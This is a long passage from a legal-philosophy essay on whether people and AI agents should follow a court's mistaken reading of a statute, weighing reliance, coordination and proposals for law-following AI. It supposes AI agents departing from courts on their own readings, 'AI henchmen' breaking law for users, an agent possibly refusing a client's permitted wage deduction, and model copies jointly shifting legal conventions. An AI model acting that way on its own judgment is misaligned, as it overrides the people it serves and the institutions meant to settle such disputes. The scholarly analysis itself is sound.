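*Kleinwort Benson* reduces the harm of following a mistaken official reading, though it may seem to weaken the argument that people should follow official readings. Suppose a firm pays a fee of 5,000 for late termination because the court says that its e-mailed notice was void. If the firm has a good chance of recovering the money when a higher court corrects the mistake, it has less reason to fight over the fee now. This doesn't apply to a mistake that sends someone to prison, because the lost time can't be returned.

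### Following an official statement of the law

Ignorance of the law is usually no defense to a crime, but many American states make an exception for people who relied on what officials said the law was. Section 2.04(3)(b) of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, gives a defense to someone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong. The statement can be in a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an interpretation by the body responsible for the law. The defendant has to prove the reliance.

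A federal appeals court applied a similar principle in *United States v. Albertini* (1987). The court had earlier reversed James Albertini's conviction for entering a military base after being ordered to stay away. He then went back to protest, and the Supreme Court later restored the conviction. The appeals court held that the government could not punish him for acting on the reversal while it stood.

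Police arrested Julio Marrero, a federal prison guard, for carrying a pistol in a Manhattan club. New York exempted "peace officers" from its ban, and he read the definition as including federal guards. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the charge, but an appeals court reinstated it by three votes to two. In *People v. Marrero* (1987), New York's highest court upheld his conviction by four votes to three. The majority held that reading a statute for oneself, even reasonably, is not the same as relying on an official statement, and feared that a broader defense would encourage mistakes about the law.

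One explanation for the difference is that the state told Albertini that his conduct was lawful, so it would be unfair to punish him for believing it. Nobody in authority had told Marrero that his conduct was lawful before he took the pistol into the club. Other people can also look up a court's decision and plan around it, which they can't do with a stranger's private reading of a statute. A weaker explanation for our purposes is that judges would find it hard to tell an honest private reading from an excuse thought up after an arrest, since this doesn't apply to a reader whom everyone knows to be honest and accurate.

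A private reader who is right can argue that the conduct was lawful all along, but this argument rests on the statute rather than on reliance, and it succeeds only if the court comes to agree. So someone who follows the official reading is protected if it turns out to be wrong, while someone who departs from it lacks the same protection if the court refuses to change its mind. The reliance defense only excuses what people did in reliance on an official statement, and doesn't create a duty to act on one. If a court wrongly says that employers may deduct the cost of uniforms from wages, an employer who did so may escape punishment, but other employers have no duty to start.

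In civil cases, relying on an agency's reading may protect people less than relying on a court's. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges can decide for themselves whether an agency has read a statute correctly, even if nobody challenged the agency's order when it came out. A company that followed the agency may then lose to a plaintiff with a better reading, unless the statute protects those who relied on the agency. The Truth in Lending Act, for example, protects lenders who follow their regulator's official interpretations in good faith.

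### Whether reliance assumes what it has to prove

People can reasonably expect something without being owed it. A burglar who learns that a family will be away in August may reasonably expect an empty house, but the family owes the burglar nothing if it comes home early. Defenders of reliance therefore say that only legitimate reliance counts. This invites the objection that their argument is circular. Firms should follow the mistaken ruling because others relied on it, but those others were entitled to rely on it only if firms already had a duty to follow it.

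The argument isn't circular if something else made the reliance legitimate. In Varsava's account, the court makes it legitimate by following precedent and telling people that it will. Between two firms, their past dealings may make it legitimate. Neither basis depends on the judges having read the statute correctly. Coordination can be a reason to follow the reading even if nobody is entitled to rely on it, since a sender only has to predict where the clerk will look.

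Kozel raises a harder version of the objection. American courts say openly that they may overrule their precedents, so he thinks one could argue that it is unreasonable to rely on a precedent lasting. People insure themselves against other risks, and perhaps they should insure against overruling too. He also denies that precedents are promises, since a court that overrules one is only using an option it had reserved.

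Varsava replies that people are justified in relying on promises even though they know some people break them. She also cites Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992) that it is always justifiable to rely on a clear holding that the Court has not abandoned. Varsava thinks such reliance can be justified even when there are signs that the Court may change its mind. On that view, someone who left a secure job to join the Federal Trade Commission in 2023 could justifiably rely on the 1935 precedent that protected its members, although the justices had spent years narrowing it and would overrule it in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

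Even when it is reasonable to rely on a ruling, it is possible to rely on it too much. Suppose a machine for sorting paper notices costs 9,000 and saves 3,000 a year for as long as the paper ruling lasts. If there is a 20 percent chance at the end of each year that the court will drop the ruling, it will last five years on average, so the machine will save about 15,000 and is worth buying. If the chance is 50 percent, the ruling will last two years on average, and the machine will save only 6,000. A supplier that buys it anyway has relied too heavily. If the law covered every such loss, the supplier would have no reason to hold back, and someone else would pay for its gamble. So Kozel's point doesn't defeat all reliance claims, but limits them to what a sensible person would have risked.

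Kozel proposes paying less attention to past reliance and more to how much disruption an overruling would cause in the future. Suppose one supplier has already spent 9,000 on a machine that an overruling would make useless, and another has spent nothing but would need 5,000 to retrain its staff for e-mail. A court that looked at past reliance would favor the first supplier, while one that looked at future disruption would count the second supplier's 5,000 and leave out the money the first has already spent. Under Kozel's approach, courts would not have to decide whose reliance was legitimate. Kozel grants that it may give too little weight to fairness.

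His proposal suits a court better than a private reader. A court that drops the paper rule disrupts thousands of firms at once, while one customer who sends an e-mail disrupts very little, so avoiding disruption would rarely give a private reader much reason to conform.

### People the mistake helped and people it hurt

Counting reliance can also be unfair to the victims of a mistaken reading. When a court wrongly gives one group an advantage, that group plans around it and after twenty years can point to contracts, buildings and payrolls, while the people who lost out may have nothing similar. In Varsava's example, people can claim reliance only if an earlier decision gave them a right to clean air. If that decision had mistakenly denied them the right, they would have breathed dirty air for twenty years and have no reliance interest, while the factory would have one.

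School segregation is an extreme case of reliance. The Supreme Court had approved segregation by law in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), and by 1954 southern states had built two sets of schools. Their reliance on *Plessy*, measured by plans and spending alone, was enormous, but almost nobody now thinks that this was a good reason to keep the decision. Varsava accepts that reliance can be unworthy of protection because of its character, and reliance on a power to wrong other people seems a clear example.

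In commercial cases, we should distinguish between kinds of loss. Suppose the ruling that notices must be on paper led a supplier to spend 4,000 on its mail room, and the supplier also earns 10,000 a year from customers whose e-mailed notices don't count. When the court corrects the mistake, the mail room spending is wasted and the yearly income stops. The supplier has some claim to sympathy for the first loss, because it spent the money to do what the court required. The second is only the end of a windfall that other firms paid for.

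The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), when it overruled the decision in which Scalia had written about justifiable reliance. Under the old rule, a state could not make a retailer collect its sales tax unless the retailer had a physical presence there. Online sellers had built businesses on this rule, and some advertised their goods as tax-free. The majority said only legitimate reliance counts, and it gave no weight to an advantage that existed largely because customers didn't pay tax they already owed.

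These distinctions reduce the unfairness but don't remove it. A rule that counts only concrete reliance, as in *Dobbs*, will tend to help people with property and contracts to arrange. Anyone who considers reliance should therefore weigh it against the continuing harm to the mistake's victims, which also grows with time. A prison that has planned its staffing around a cook's full sentence can reorganize its shifts, but the cook can't get back the extra 90 days.

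### Warning people or paying them

If the reason to follow a mistaken reading is that others would lose if someone departed from it, a person who prevents or repairs that loss may be free to depart. A customer could tell its supplier in January that from June it will send notices by e-mail instead of on paper, and offer to pay for the change. The supplier could then retrain its clerk and stop buying filing cabinets. Payment alone would cover the supplier's loss but wouldn't get the e-mails read, whereas a warning can prevent the loss and get them read if the supplier acts on it.

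Some losses from reliance are hard to compensate. In one of Hurd's examples, a man promises to look after his mother so that his sister can take a vacation, but after a few days he hires a companion to do it. The sister had refused to go away before because their mother was afraid of having a stranger in the house. She was relying on her brother to provide the care himself, and paying for a companion doesn't make up for his absence. Similarly, money may make up for a wasted machine but not for a career or a family that someone planned around a right.

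Legislatures can usually soften a change better than judges. Varsava observes that elected officials hear more directly about the losses a change would cause and about ways to compensate people for them. The South Dakota law at issue in *Wayfair* did not apply to past sales and exempted sellers who did little business in the state. Judges can sometimes overturn a reading for the future only, but they are reluctant to. In *Re Spectrum Plus* (2005), the House of Lords rejected a view of a standard loan document that banks had relied on since a 1979 judgment. The Lords accepted that they might limit such a ruling to future cases in exceptional circumstances, but found that the banks' reliance was not exceptional enough.

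A private reader has the most freedom to depart from a court's reading when only one other party has relied on it and that party is easy to reach. A customer with one supplier can call to warn the supplier or negotiate a payment. But someone who registers land under the correct reading of a statute, when the court and everyone else use a different one, may mislead lenders and buyers who will not consult the register for another ten years. The reader can't warn them or negotiate a payment, because nobody yet knows who they are.

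## An AI agent that reads the law better than the courts

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer without a human directing each step. It could spot a court's misreading of a statute far more often than a person with one notice to send, because it could reread every relevant statute each time its client needs to act. Suppose an agent manages contracts for a chain of bakeries that must end a flour contract by June 30. The agent correctly concludes that the statute allows notice by e-mail and that the high court overlooked the definition that permits it.

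In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers build agents that refuse to act illegally even when their users tell them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen," which would break the law whenever that served the user's interests. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government work. In the online version, they say that an agent should sometimes be able to do something it thinks may be illegal. A law-following agent first has to decide what the law is, and they leave open how it should do that.

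### Its own judgment or a prediction about judges

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two methods. The agent could rely on its own considered judgment, in which case the bakeries' agent would send an e-mail. They worry that an agent might reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. Alternatively, the agent could predict how a court would decide and act on its prediction. They find this more appealing because it ties the agent to a human source of authority over what the law means. The bakeries' agent would then print the notice if the high court seemed likely to stand by its ruling.

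They also point out limits to predicting what courts will do. Some rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. And an agent shouldn't be able to call an act lawful because it expects to bribe the judge or hide the evidence. They compare the agent to federal judges who have to apply unclear state law. These judges predict how the state's highest court would rule, but it would be wrong to base that prediction on one justice being easy to bribe.

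A further difficulty is that an agent that reads the law better than the judges may also be able to influence them lawfully. The judges missed a definition, and they might change their minds if someone showed it to them. Suppose the chance that they would accept e-mail is 10 percent if nobody mentions the definition and 80 percent if the bakeries' lawyers do. The agent's prediction then depends on whether it assumes the lawyers will mention it. Neither figure measures the chance that the supplier's clerk will open an e-mail tomorrow, so an agent that predicts courts perfectly could still send a notice that nobody reads.

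More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss the proposal. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) treats predicting judgments as a crucial task for such agents, but adds that legal systems also depend on explanations of legal conclusions. It also discusses whether an agent should be a textualist, who keeps to a statute's words, or a purposivist, who looks to its aims. Developers have to make that choice, which affects how often an agent will disagree with the courts but doesn't settle what it should do when it disagrees.

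Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers agents that take what H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view, meaning they would judge their own conduct by the law whether or not anyone would punish them. Kolt thinks this would be highly desirable if developers could achieve it, partly because such an agent might respect the spirit of a law as well as its letter. But the bakeries' agent could take this attitude toward the statute, which allows e-mail, or toward the rule that courts decide what statutes mean, and Kolt doesn't say which should prevail.

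The companies' published rules for their models also give law a place without settling this question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, said that customizing a model should never override its more important principles, but made an exception for legal compliance. In October 2026 the company reorganized the document around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also from OpenAI, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

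Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the final authority on the values and behavior that the company intends for its model Claude. As Kolt observes, obeying the law is not among the constitution's "hard constraints." Anthropic's chief executive has said that a constitution for AI models could begin with a section that takes precedence over the rest, and Kolt suggests that law could be that section. Even then, a model told to put the law first would need guidance on whether to follow the statute as written or as the court had read it.

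### Accuracy, legitimacy and other people's plans

These proposals give several reasons for an agent to defer to courts, but not all of them apply to an agent that reads the law better than judges do. The worry about unorthodox conclusions is partly that they will be wrong, which we have ruled out by assuming that the agent is right about the statute. The rest of the worry is about stability, since even a correct reading can cause trouble if nobody else expects it.

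Arguments from legitimacy don't depend on who reads the law better. According to the Lawfare proceedings, one advantage of aligning AI with law instead of morality is that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate constraint than moral principles from outside the law. By itself, this argument favors the bakeries' agent over the court, since the legislature enacted the definition that the judges missed. It favors the court only if we add that the public has given judges, not AI companies, the job of deciding disputes about what laws mean.

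OpenAI makes a similar argument about morality. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants its models to follow instructions from a chain of command, not to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." Likewise, a company whose agents all acted on their own readings of statutes would be deciding what the law means for a great many people who never gave it that power.

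This is a good reason for an agent not to impose its reading on others, but a weaker reason for the bakeries' agent to print a notice. Any customer may act on their own reading of a statute at their own risk and defend it in court, and the bakeries can do the same through an agent.

The proposals contain much less about other people's plans. O’Keefe and colleagues begin by observing that law benefits societies partly by coordinating what people do, and their remark about stability supports the same idea. But when they discuss how an agent should decide what the law requires, they don't mention people who have arranged their affairs around a settled reading. The workshop's discussions of legal reasoning and automated compliance don't mention them either. Kolt comes closer, warning that agents that write laws at superhuman speed could change the rules faster than humans can learn them. This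 could disrupt people's plans, but the warning is about agents that make law rather than an agent that disagrees with a court.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, study agreement directly, although they test rules that developers write for models, not public statutes. They asked five AI models to judge whether replies in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an Anthropic constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the five most disputed rules, they then told the models to use methods borrowed from legal interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly. This generally reduced disagreement, though some methods didn't help with some rules.

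He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five models give the same answer and about 0.97 bits when they split three to two. Entropy measures consistency, not accuracy, because it is 0 whichever answer the models agree on. Consistency is close to what coordination requires, and He and colleagues mention that courts follow precedent partly to make law stable and predictable. But they measure agreement only among the models. If all five models read "in writing" to include e-mail, the entropy would be 0 even though the supplier's clerk would still be relying on the post.

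Other people's plans can also count against the official reading. The Lawfare proceedings warn that automated monitoring could lead to rarely enforced rules being applied more aggressively than legislators ever intended. Suppose firms have accepted e-mailed notices for years despite the ruling. Then a supplier's new agent finds the ruling and rejects an e-mail that a customer had good reason to expect would count. The agent upsets the customer's plans by following the court.

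### One agent under four accounts

The bakeries' agent could use Finnis's, Raz's, Regan's or Alexander and Schauer's account to decide how to send its notice. The table omits the risk of losing a lawsuit, which is a reason to send the notice on paper whichever account the agent uses.

| The supplier | Finnis | Raz | Regan | Alexander and Schauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reads only the post** | Paper | Paper | Paper | Paper |
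| **Has agreed to accept e-mail** | Probably paper, once the ruling is well established | E-mail | E-mail | Courts should insist on paper, but the agent may be right to use e-mail |
| **Reads only e-mail, like every other supplier** | Little reason for paper | E-mail | E-mail | Paper, until the court changes its ruling |

In the first row, all four accounts favor paper, each for its own reason, and the agent's skill with statutes makes no difference.

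They disagree about the second row. Raz and Regan see no coordination reason to print a notice for a supplier that is happy with e-mail. Finnis is harder to place because his answer depends on how established the ruling is. Soon after the ruling, an agent whose client wasn't a party to the case might reasonably give it little weight, but once it is part of the settled law, saving a courier's fee is far too weak a reason to depart from it. Alexander and Schauer would see this situation as an example of the gap between what a court should demand of everyone and what one sender should do.

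In the third row, the ruling no longer guides anyone. Finnis based the presumption of authority on whose word people will in fact follow, so the agent should have little reason to follow a ruling that everyone ignores. Alexander and Schauer could answer that people still accept the court as their interpreter in general, and that a firm shouldn't decide for itself which rulings have lapsed. The drawback of their position here is that a printed notice would reach nobody, so the agent would have to send an e-mail as well.

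Raz and Regan disagree about what the agent should do when it isn't sure which channel the clerk watches, because only Raz would have it disregard the convenience of e-mail. Regan's indicator-rules are for people who can't check each case. An agent that can reread the statute in a second doesn't need such a rule to find out what the statute means, but it may still need one to guess how an unfamiliar office handles its mail.

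On Finnis's account, the agent's cleverness may even increase its need for authority. An agent that finds six lawful ways to end a contract, when the supplier can prepare for only one or two, has the same difficulty as a committee with six good timetables.

### Four directions of disagreement

The paper ruling denies the e-mail legal effect, so a firm that sends one breaks no law but, according to the court, still has a contract. Agents and courts can disagree in other ways too, and other people's plans matter much more in some of these disagreements than in others.

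| The court | The agent's reading | Example | What satisfies both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbids an act** | It is lawful | Releasing hot water into a river | Cooling the water first |
| **Permits an act** | It is unlawful | Deducting the cost of uniforms from wages | Paying full wages |
| **Requires an act** | It is optional | Reporting a ship's position by radio every hour | Making the reports |
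| **Denies an act legal effect** | It is valid | Ending a contract by e-mail | Sending the notice on paper |

When a court forbids something, other people may plan on it not happening. If a court has said that nobody may heat a river, mills downstream may have bought machines that need cool water. An AI agent running a mill upstream may know that the statute bans only chemicals, but it would damage those machines if it acted on that reading and heated the river. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the water cool, even though the legislature never required it to.

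Things are different when the court permits what the agent thinks unlawful. Suppose the agent runs the bakeries' payroll, and the court has wrongly held that employers may deduct 30 a year from each worker's wages for a uniform. If the agent doesn't make the deduction, 1,000 workers each receive 30 more than they expected. The agent isn't disobeying the court, because the ruling allows the deduction but doesn't require it, and other employers can go on deducting. The bakeries lose 30,000, which may matter a great deal to them, but nobody else has to change their plans.

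Holding back from an act that a court has permitted rarely disrupts anyone's plans, so coordination gives an agent little reason to use a permission that it believes the court granted by mistake. There are exceptions. Suppose the court allows trucks to unload before 6 a.m., and a delivery firm's agent correctly thinks the statute forbids it. If the truck waits, a bakery that expects flour at 5 a.m. will have no bread to sell. But the bakery is relying on the delivery rather than on the court's ruling, and the agent can usually avoid the harm by giving a few weeks' warning.

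Coordination gives the payroll agent no reason to make the deduction, but that doesn't mean it should refuse if the bakeries tell it to. They have chosen to do something that the courts allow, and an agent that blocked the deduction for every employer using it would be enforcing its own reading on people who never accepted it as a judge. But the workers are losing money that the statute gives them. For small sums, it seems reasonable for the agent to explain the statute and let the client decide. If a court has mistakenly permitted something that would seriously injure people, the agent has a strong reason to refuse because of the injury, rather than because of its reading of the statute.

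When a court mistakenly requires something the law leaves optional, the resulting practice may be valuable or useless. If every ship entering a harbor reports its position each hour, other pilots will take silence to mean that the channel is empty. A ship's AI agent that correctly reads the reports as voluntary could cause a collision if it stopped sending them. But if the court requires firms to file a quarterly form that nobody reads, no one's plans depend on the form, so there is no coordination reason to file it.

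Coordination is usually the strongest reason to follow a court where the court denies an act legal effect, because the value of a legal effect depends largely on how others respond. Even if the agent believes that its e-mail ended the flour contract, the bakeries gain little if the supplier keeps delivering, the bank keeps paying the invoices and the insurer still lists the contract as a liability. The mill, by contrast, saves money as soon as it stops cooling its hot water, however others read the statute.

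In all four directions, some course of conduct satisfies both readings. In three of them, that course is to do what the court wants. When the court is the more lenient, it is to do what the agent's own reading requires. The two readings conflict outright only when one requires what the other forbids. In the prison cook's case, for example, the statute requires the governor to release the cook 90 days early, but the court's reading requires the governor to wait.

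An agent could also use whichever reading suits its client. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined telling an AI with access to all the world's laws to pursue "maximum profit legally." Such an agent might deduct the uniforms because the court allows it, and heat the river because the statute allows it. It would have a respectable legal argument each time, but its client would escape the burdens of both readings while its neighbors bore them. Finnis's complaint about people who pick and choose among laws applies well to this agent. It applies much less to an agent that departs from the court's reading only when the correct reading requires more of its client.

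### Between obeying and deviating

The agent rarely has to choose between quietly obeying the court and quietly defying it. For the flour contract, it can send the notice by courier for 40 and e-mail a copy for nothing. This satisfies both readings, and the e-mail is useful if the clerk has started to watch the inbox. When doing both costs so little, the agent hardly needs a theory of authority. Whether to follow the court's reading is a more pressing question for the mill, which may have to spend a million on a cooling tower.

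The agent can also tell its client that the statute allows e-mail, that the high court has held otherwise and that the supplier seems to read only its post. The bakeries need all three facts, because a client who hears only that e-mail is lawful may send an e-mail and pay for months of unwanted flour. The Lawfare proceedings suggest that an agent should consult human lawyers in some situations, but warn that doing so for every legal question would make it much less efficient. Paying a lawyer 300 for an hour is clearly worthwhile when the question concerns a cooling tower, but not when it concerns a courier's fee of 40.

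If the stakes are high enough, the client can ask a court for a new ruling before anyone departs from the old one, as Marvel did when it wanted to stop paying royalties. The bakeries would have to bring the case themselves because, as Kolt notes, AI agents lack legal personhood and the standing to sue. A lawsuit that costs 50,000 isn't worthwhile for one notice. But if 5,000 firms each send ten notices a year by courier, they spend 2 million a year in total, and their trade association might pay for the case. A new ruling would also reach every supplier at about the same time, unlike an e-mail from one customer.

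The client can follow the ruling while arguing against it. Suppose the agent sends both the e-mail and the paper notice on June 28, but the courier is late and the paper arrives on July 2. Under the court's reading, the bakeries owe for another month of flour. They could accept the deliveries, pay under protest and sue to get the money back, arguing that the e-mail was valid notice. The supplier would know what to expect throughout, and the judges would have a real dispute that depended on the overlooked definition.

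O'Keefe and colleagues say that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. That may be true where a court will hear a challenge only from someone who has broken the rule. But where a client can pay first and argue afterwards, the law can change with much less disruption. The client can also publish the agent's analysis so that other firms and their lawyers can check it, or ask the legislature to restate its definition.

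These options take time, and someone has to bear the mistake in the meantime. That is tolerable when the burden is a courier's fee, but much less so for the cook, who may have served the extra 90 days before an appeal is over. The prison governor can still ask for an urgent hearing or support the cook's petition, but if those fail, the governor has no other way to satisfy both readings.

### Whether an agent that can predict people needs a court

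If courts are useful because they tell people what others will do, an agent that can predict this for itself does not need them where practices are settled. Raz and Regan would both agree that once the clerk has a habit of opening the post, the agent only has to know about the habit. In the earlier example of 100 confident senders, the group lost heavily because only 20 were right that their suppliers read e-mail. An agent that could pick out those 20 suppliers would send 20 e-mails and 80 letters, save 20 units and lose nothing.

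But we have assumed only that the agent reads statutes better than judges do, and predicting people is a different skill. The agent would also often need the ruling to predict what people will do. If the bakeries have never dealt with a certain supplier, the best evidence of where its clerk looks may be that a court, in a famous decision, told every supplier to look in the post.

Prediction also can't settle which of two outcomes will occur when each depends on what people expect. Suppose the supplier has an agent too, which decides each morning whether to watch the post or the inbox, and that each agent predicts the other perfectly. They will be right whether both expect paper or both expect e-mail. Their skill ensures that they will match once they have a starting point, but it gives them no reason to pick one method over the other. Even a ruling that misreads the statute can give them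 that starting point.

The two agents could also exchange messages and agree on e-mail in less than a second. Finnis thought this kind of coordination, by unanimity, was workable in small groups but not in a whole community. It may well make the court unnecessary for a single contract between two firms. It is less useful for an entry in a land register, because future buyers can't yet agree to anything.

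Prediction also does not help when each person would like to be the only exception. An agent that predicts perfectly may know that every other mill will keep cooling its water and that nobody will trace a little extra heat to its own client. Better prediction then makes it easier to take advantage of the others. Finnis's farmer needed a reason to comply even when a secret breach would be advantageous, and an agent that can tell exactly which breaches will stay secret needs that reason more than the farmer did.

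### Whether deference hides mistakes that only the agent can see

One objection is that an agent that follows the court for the sake of other people's plans keeps everyone under the wrong rule. If the agent prints every notice, the judges may never learn about the definition. A court's mistake might then last for decades even though an agent found it on the first day.

The agent can still act on the court's reading while arguing for its own. The bakeries can send paper notices and tell judges, legislators and trade journals about the definition. Sending notices by e-mail would alert almost nobody to the definition, and a supplier that received one would probably think the sender had forgotten the ruling.

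This reply works best for mistakes that people can recognize once someone points them out, such as an overlooked definition. Proving other mistakes might require an argument too long or strange for any human judge to follow. Kolt worries that law could become unintelligible to humans if agents come to write judicial opinions in this way. The agent might never persuade a court of such a mistake, and acting on its own reading wouldn't correct it either. Other people would see that the agent had departed from the ruling but couldn't work out what rule it was following, so they couldn't plan around it. Its client might benefit, but everyone else would still have the mistaken rule and would be less sure what to expect from the client.

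The objection is stronger when the court's mistake does serious harm. If only the agent can see that the statute entitles the cook to go home, allowing the agent to write articles about it does little to help the cook. But protecting other people's plans was never a strong reason to keep the cook in prison, so any case for making the agent wait has to rest on legitimacy or the need to settle disputes.

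An agent's loyalty to its client may do more to hide judicial mistakes than its deference to courts does. The bakeries gain 30,000 a year from the ruling on uniforms and don't want it corrected. If they tell their agent to keep its analysis confidential, the workers may never hear that the statute protects them, whether or not the agent makes the deductions. The online version of *Law-Following AI* includes a research question about a similar problem, that agents might exploit loopholes before lawmakers know about them. The question is how to design agents and the institutions around them so that people can find and close loopholes quickly. A way for agents to report loopholes could also work for judicial mistakes, but clients who profit from the mistakes would have reason to oppose it.

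## When many AI agents share a reading

The bakeries' agent could take other firms' conduct as fixed because one e-mail doesn't change where suppliers look for notices, but it can't if thousands of firms use copies of the same model. Given the same statute and facts, the copies will tend to reach the same conclusion, and together they may change what most firms do. Kolt expects agents that produce legal texts to run on a handful of base models, and warns of a "legal monoculture" in which agents that look different share the same biases. The same could be true of agents that send notices.

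### When a joint switch pays

In the two-reading model, let *s* be the share of AI agents among those a firm deals with. Suppose all the agents act on their own reading and everyone else follows the court. An agent then does better by staying with the other agents than by going back to the court's reading if

s > 1/2 − (2p − 1)v / (2c)

With the earlier figures (p = 0.9, v = 10 and c = 20), this threshold is 30 percent. The switch lasts above it, but below it each agent gains by switching back, so the switch fails.

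But a switch can sustain itself and still leave the agents worse off than if they had never made it. When everyone follows the court, nobody suffers a mismatch. Agents that switch together gain (2p − 1)v in accuracy, but each loses *c* whenever it deals with someone who still follows the court. Compared with everyone following the court, switching together therefore pays for the agents only if

s > 1 − (2p − 1)v / c

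which is 60 percent here. Everyone else loses too, because a share *s* of their dealings now end in a mismatch. Counting their losses, the switch does more good than harm only above 80 percent.

| Share of AI agents | Change for each agent | Change for each other firm | Average change | Would one agent gain by going back alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −8 | −4 | −4.8 | Yes |
| 40% | −4 | −8 | −6.4 | No |
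| 70% | +2 | −14 | −2.8 | No |
| 90% | +6 | −18 | +3.6 | No |

At 40 percent, each agent is worse off than before the switch, but none can do better by switching back alone. Copies of the same agent might all switch back if each reasons that the others will do whatever it does, since it would then compare only the outcomes in which they all act alike. The same reasoning could lead them to start a switch at 70 percent, which an agent that took the others' choices as fixed would never do.

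At 70 percent, most of the losses fall on firms without agents, which have only followed the court. They can limit these losses by switching too. A firm with no opinion about the statute should switch once agents make up more than half of those it deals with, while one that is 90 percent sure the court is right should wait until agents reach 70 percent. If all firms eventually switch, they gain 8 on average. Until then, a small supplier whose clerk opens only the post will miss most of its notices and may not know why.

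Copies of a model also share its mistakes. If the model misreads a statute, it could harm all its users in the same week, whereas a lawyer who makes the same mistake harms a few clients. The averages in the table account for a 10 percent chance that the agents are wrong, but they don't show that the resulting losses would all come at once.

### Whether copies really act alike

The model assumes that all the agents switch. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how often large language models, the text-generating systems behind most current AI agents, give the same answer. The study asked 16 models and 301 people to name, for example, a city, a color or a positive number. Some were asked only for a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching a partner they couldn't communicate with, and some were rewarded for differing from one. People were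 paired with other people, and models with other models.

| How often two answers matched | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any valid answer** | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| **Rewarded for matching** | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| **Rewarded for differing** | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models chose the number 1 in about 6 percent of their answers when any positive number would do, but in 79 percent when they had to match another model, so they were not just repeating their habits. They seem to have chosen an answer that would stand out to the other model.

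Even copies gave different answers more than a quarter of the time. A clear definition in a statute should be easier to agree on than a city, but agents also work from different instructions and know different facts about their clients. If three-quarters of the agents act on the shared reading, the switch sustains itself only once agents account for 40 percent of a firm's dealings, rather than 30.

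### How large a minority can overturn a convention

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how groups of copies of one language model adopt and abandon conventions. In a typical run, 24 copies met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters, but nobody told it that it belonged to a group. In three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round.

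The researchers then limited the choice to two letters, Q and M, and started each group in full agreement on one of them. They added committed agents that always played the other letter and looked for the smallest number that could make the rest switch.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
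| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Neither letter is more correct, so *v* is zero and the formula for a self-sustaining switch gives 50 percent. Most of the minorities in the table are smaller than that. One reason is that the committed agents never gave way, while the others reacted to a few recent encounters without estimating what the whole group was doing. An agent working for the bakeries couldn't afford to hold out like that, because it would pay for unwanted flour each time a supplier missed its e-mail.

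The groups also favored M over Q, although single agents without any history showed no clear preference. With Llama 3 and 3.1, all 40 groups that started with no history settled on M. The preference came from how agents responded to their first few successes and failures. If something similar happened with statutes, copies could settle on a reading for reasons unrelated to whether it was right.

Critics suggested that the models were only reproducing material from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this doesn't explain the group preferences or the tipping points. Ashery and colleagues had also replaced the letters with random strings of characters, and the groups still developed preferences.

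Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the size of the minority needed to change a group's convention depends heavily on which two conventions compete. Among copies of one DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3 percent could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63 percent. So there is no general figure for how many agents it takes to overturn a practice.

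Groups of agents may also fail to agree on a single convention. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) placed agents in networks and found that after about 200 rounds, the typical run was down to three or fewer conventions, but only a minority of runs had reached a single one. Firms that deal mostly with their neighbors could likewise end up with several local practices instead of the court's single rule.

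### Agents and people

In an economy that includes both people and AI agents, the agents also need to anticipate people. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often coordinated as well as people did, but sometimes on different answers. When the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people trying to match mostly chose money, while models mostly chose chocolate. When the options were the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice favored 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

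Mixing people's answers with a model's made matching harder. On an index where random choice scores 1, people trying to coordinate scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. Adding answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lowered the score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. When the researchers told the model to choose as a local person would, the drops shrank to 0.09 and 0.49. More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes led the model to choose a year because a local football club had won the league.

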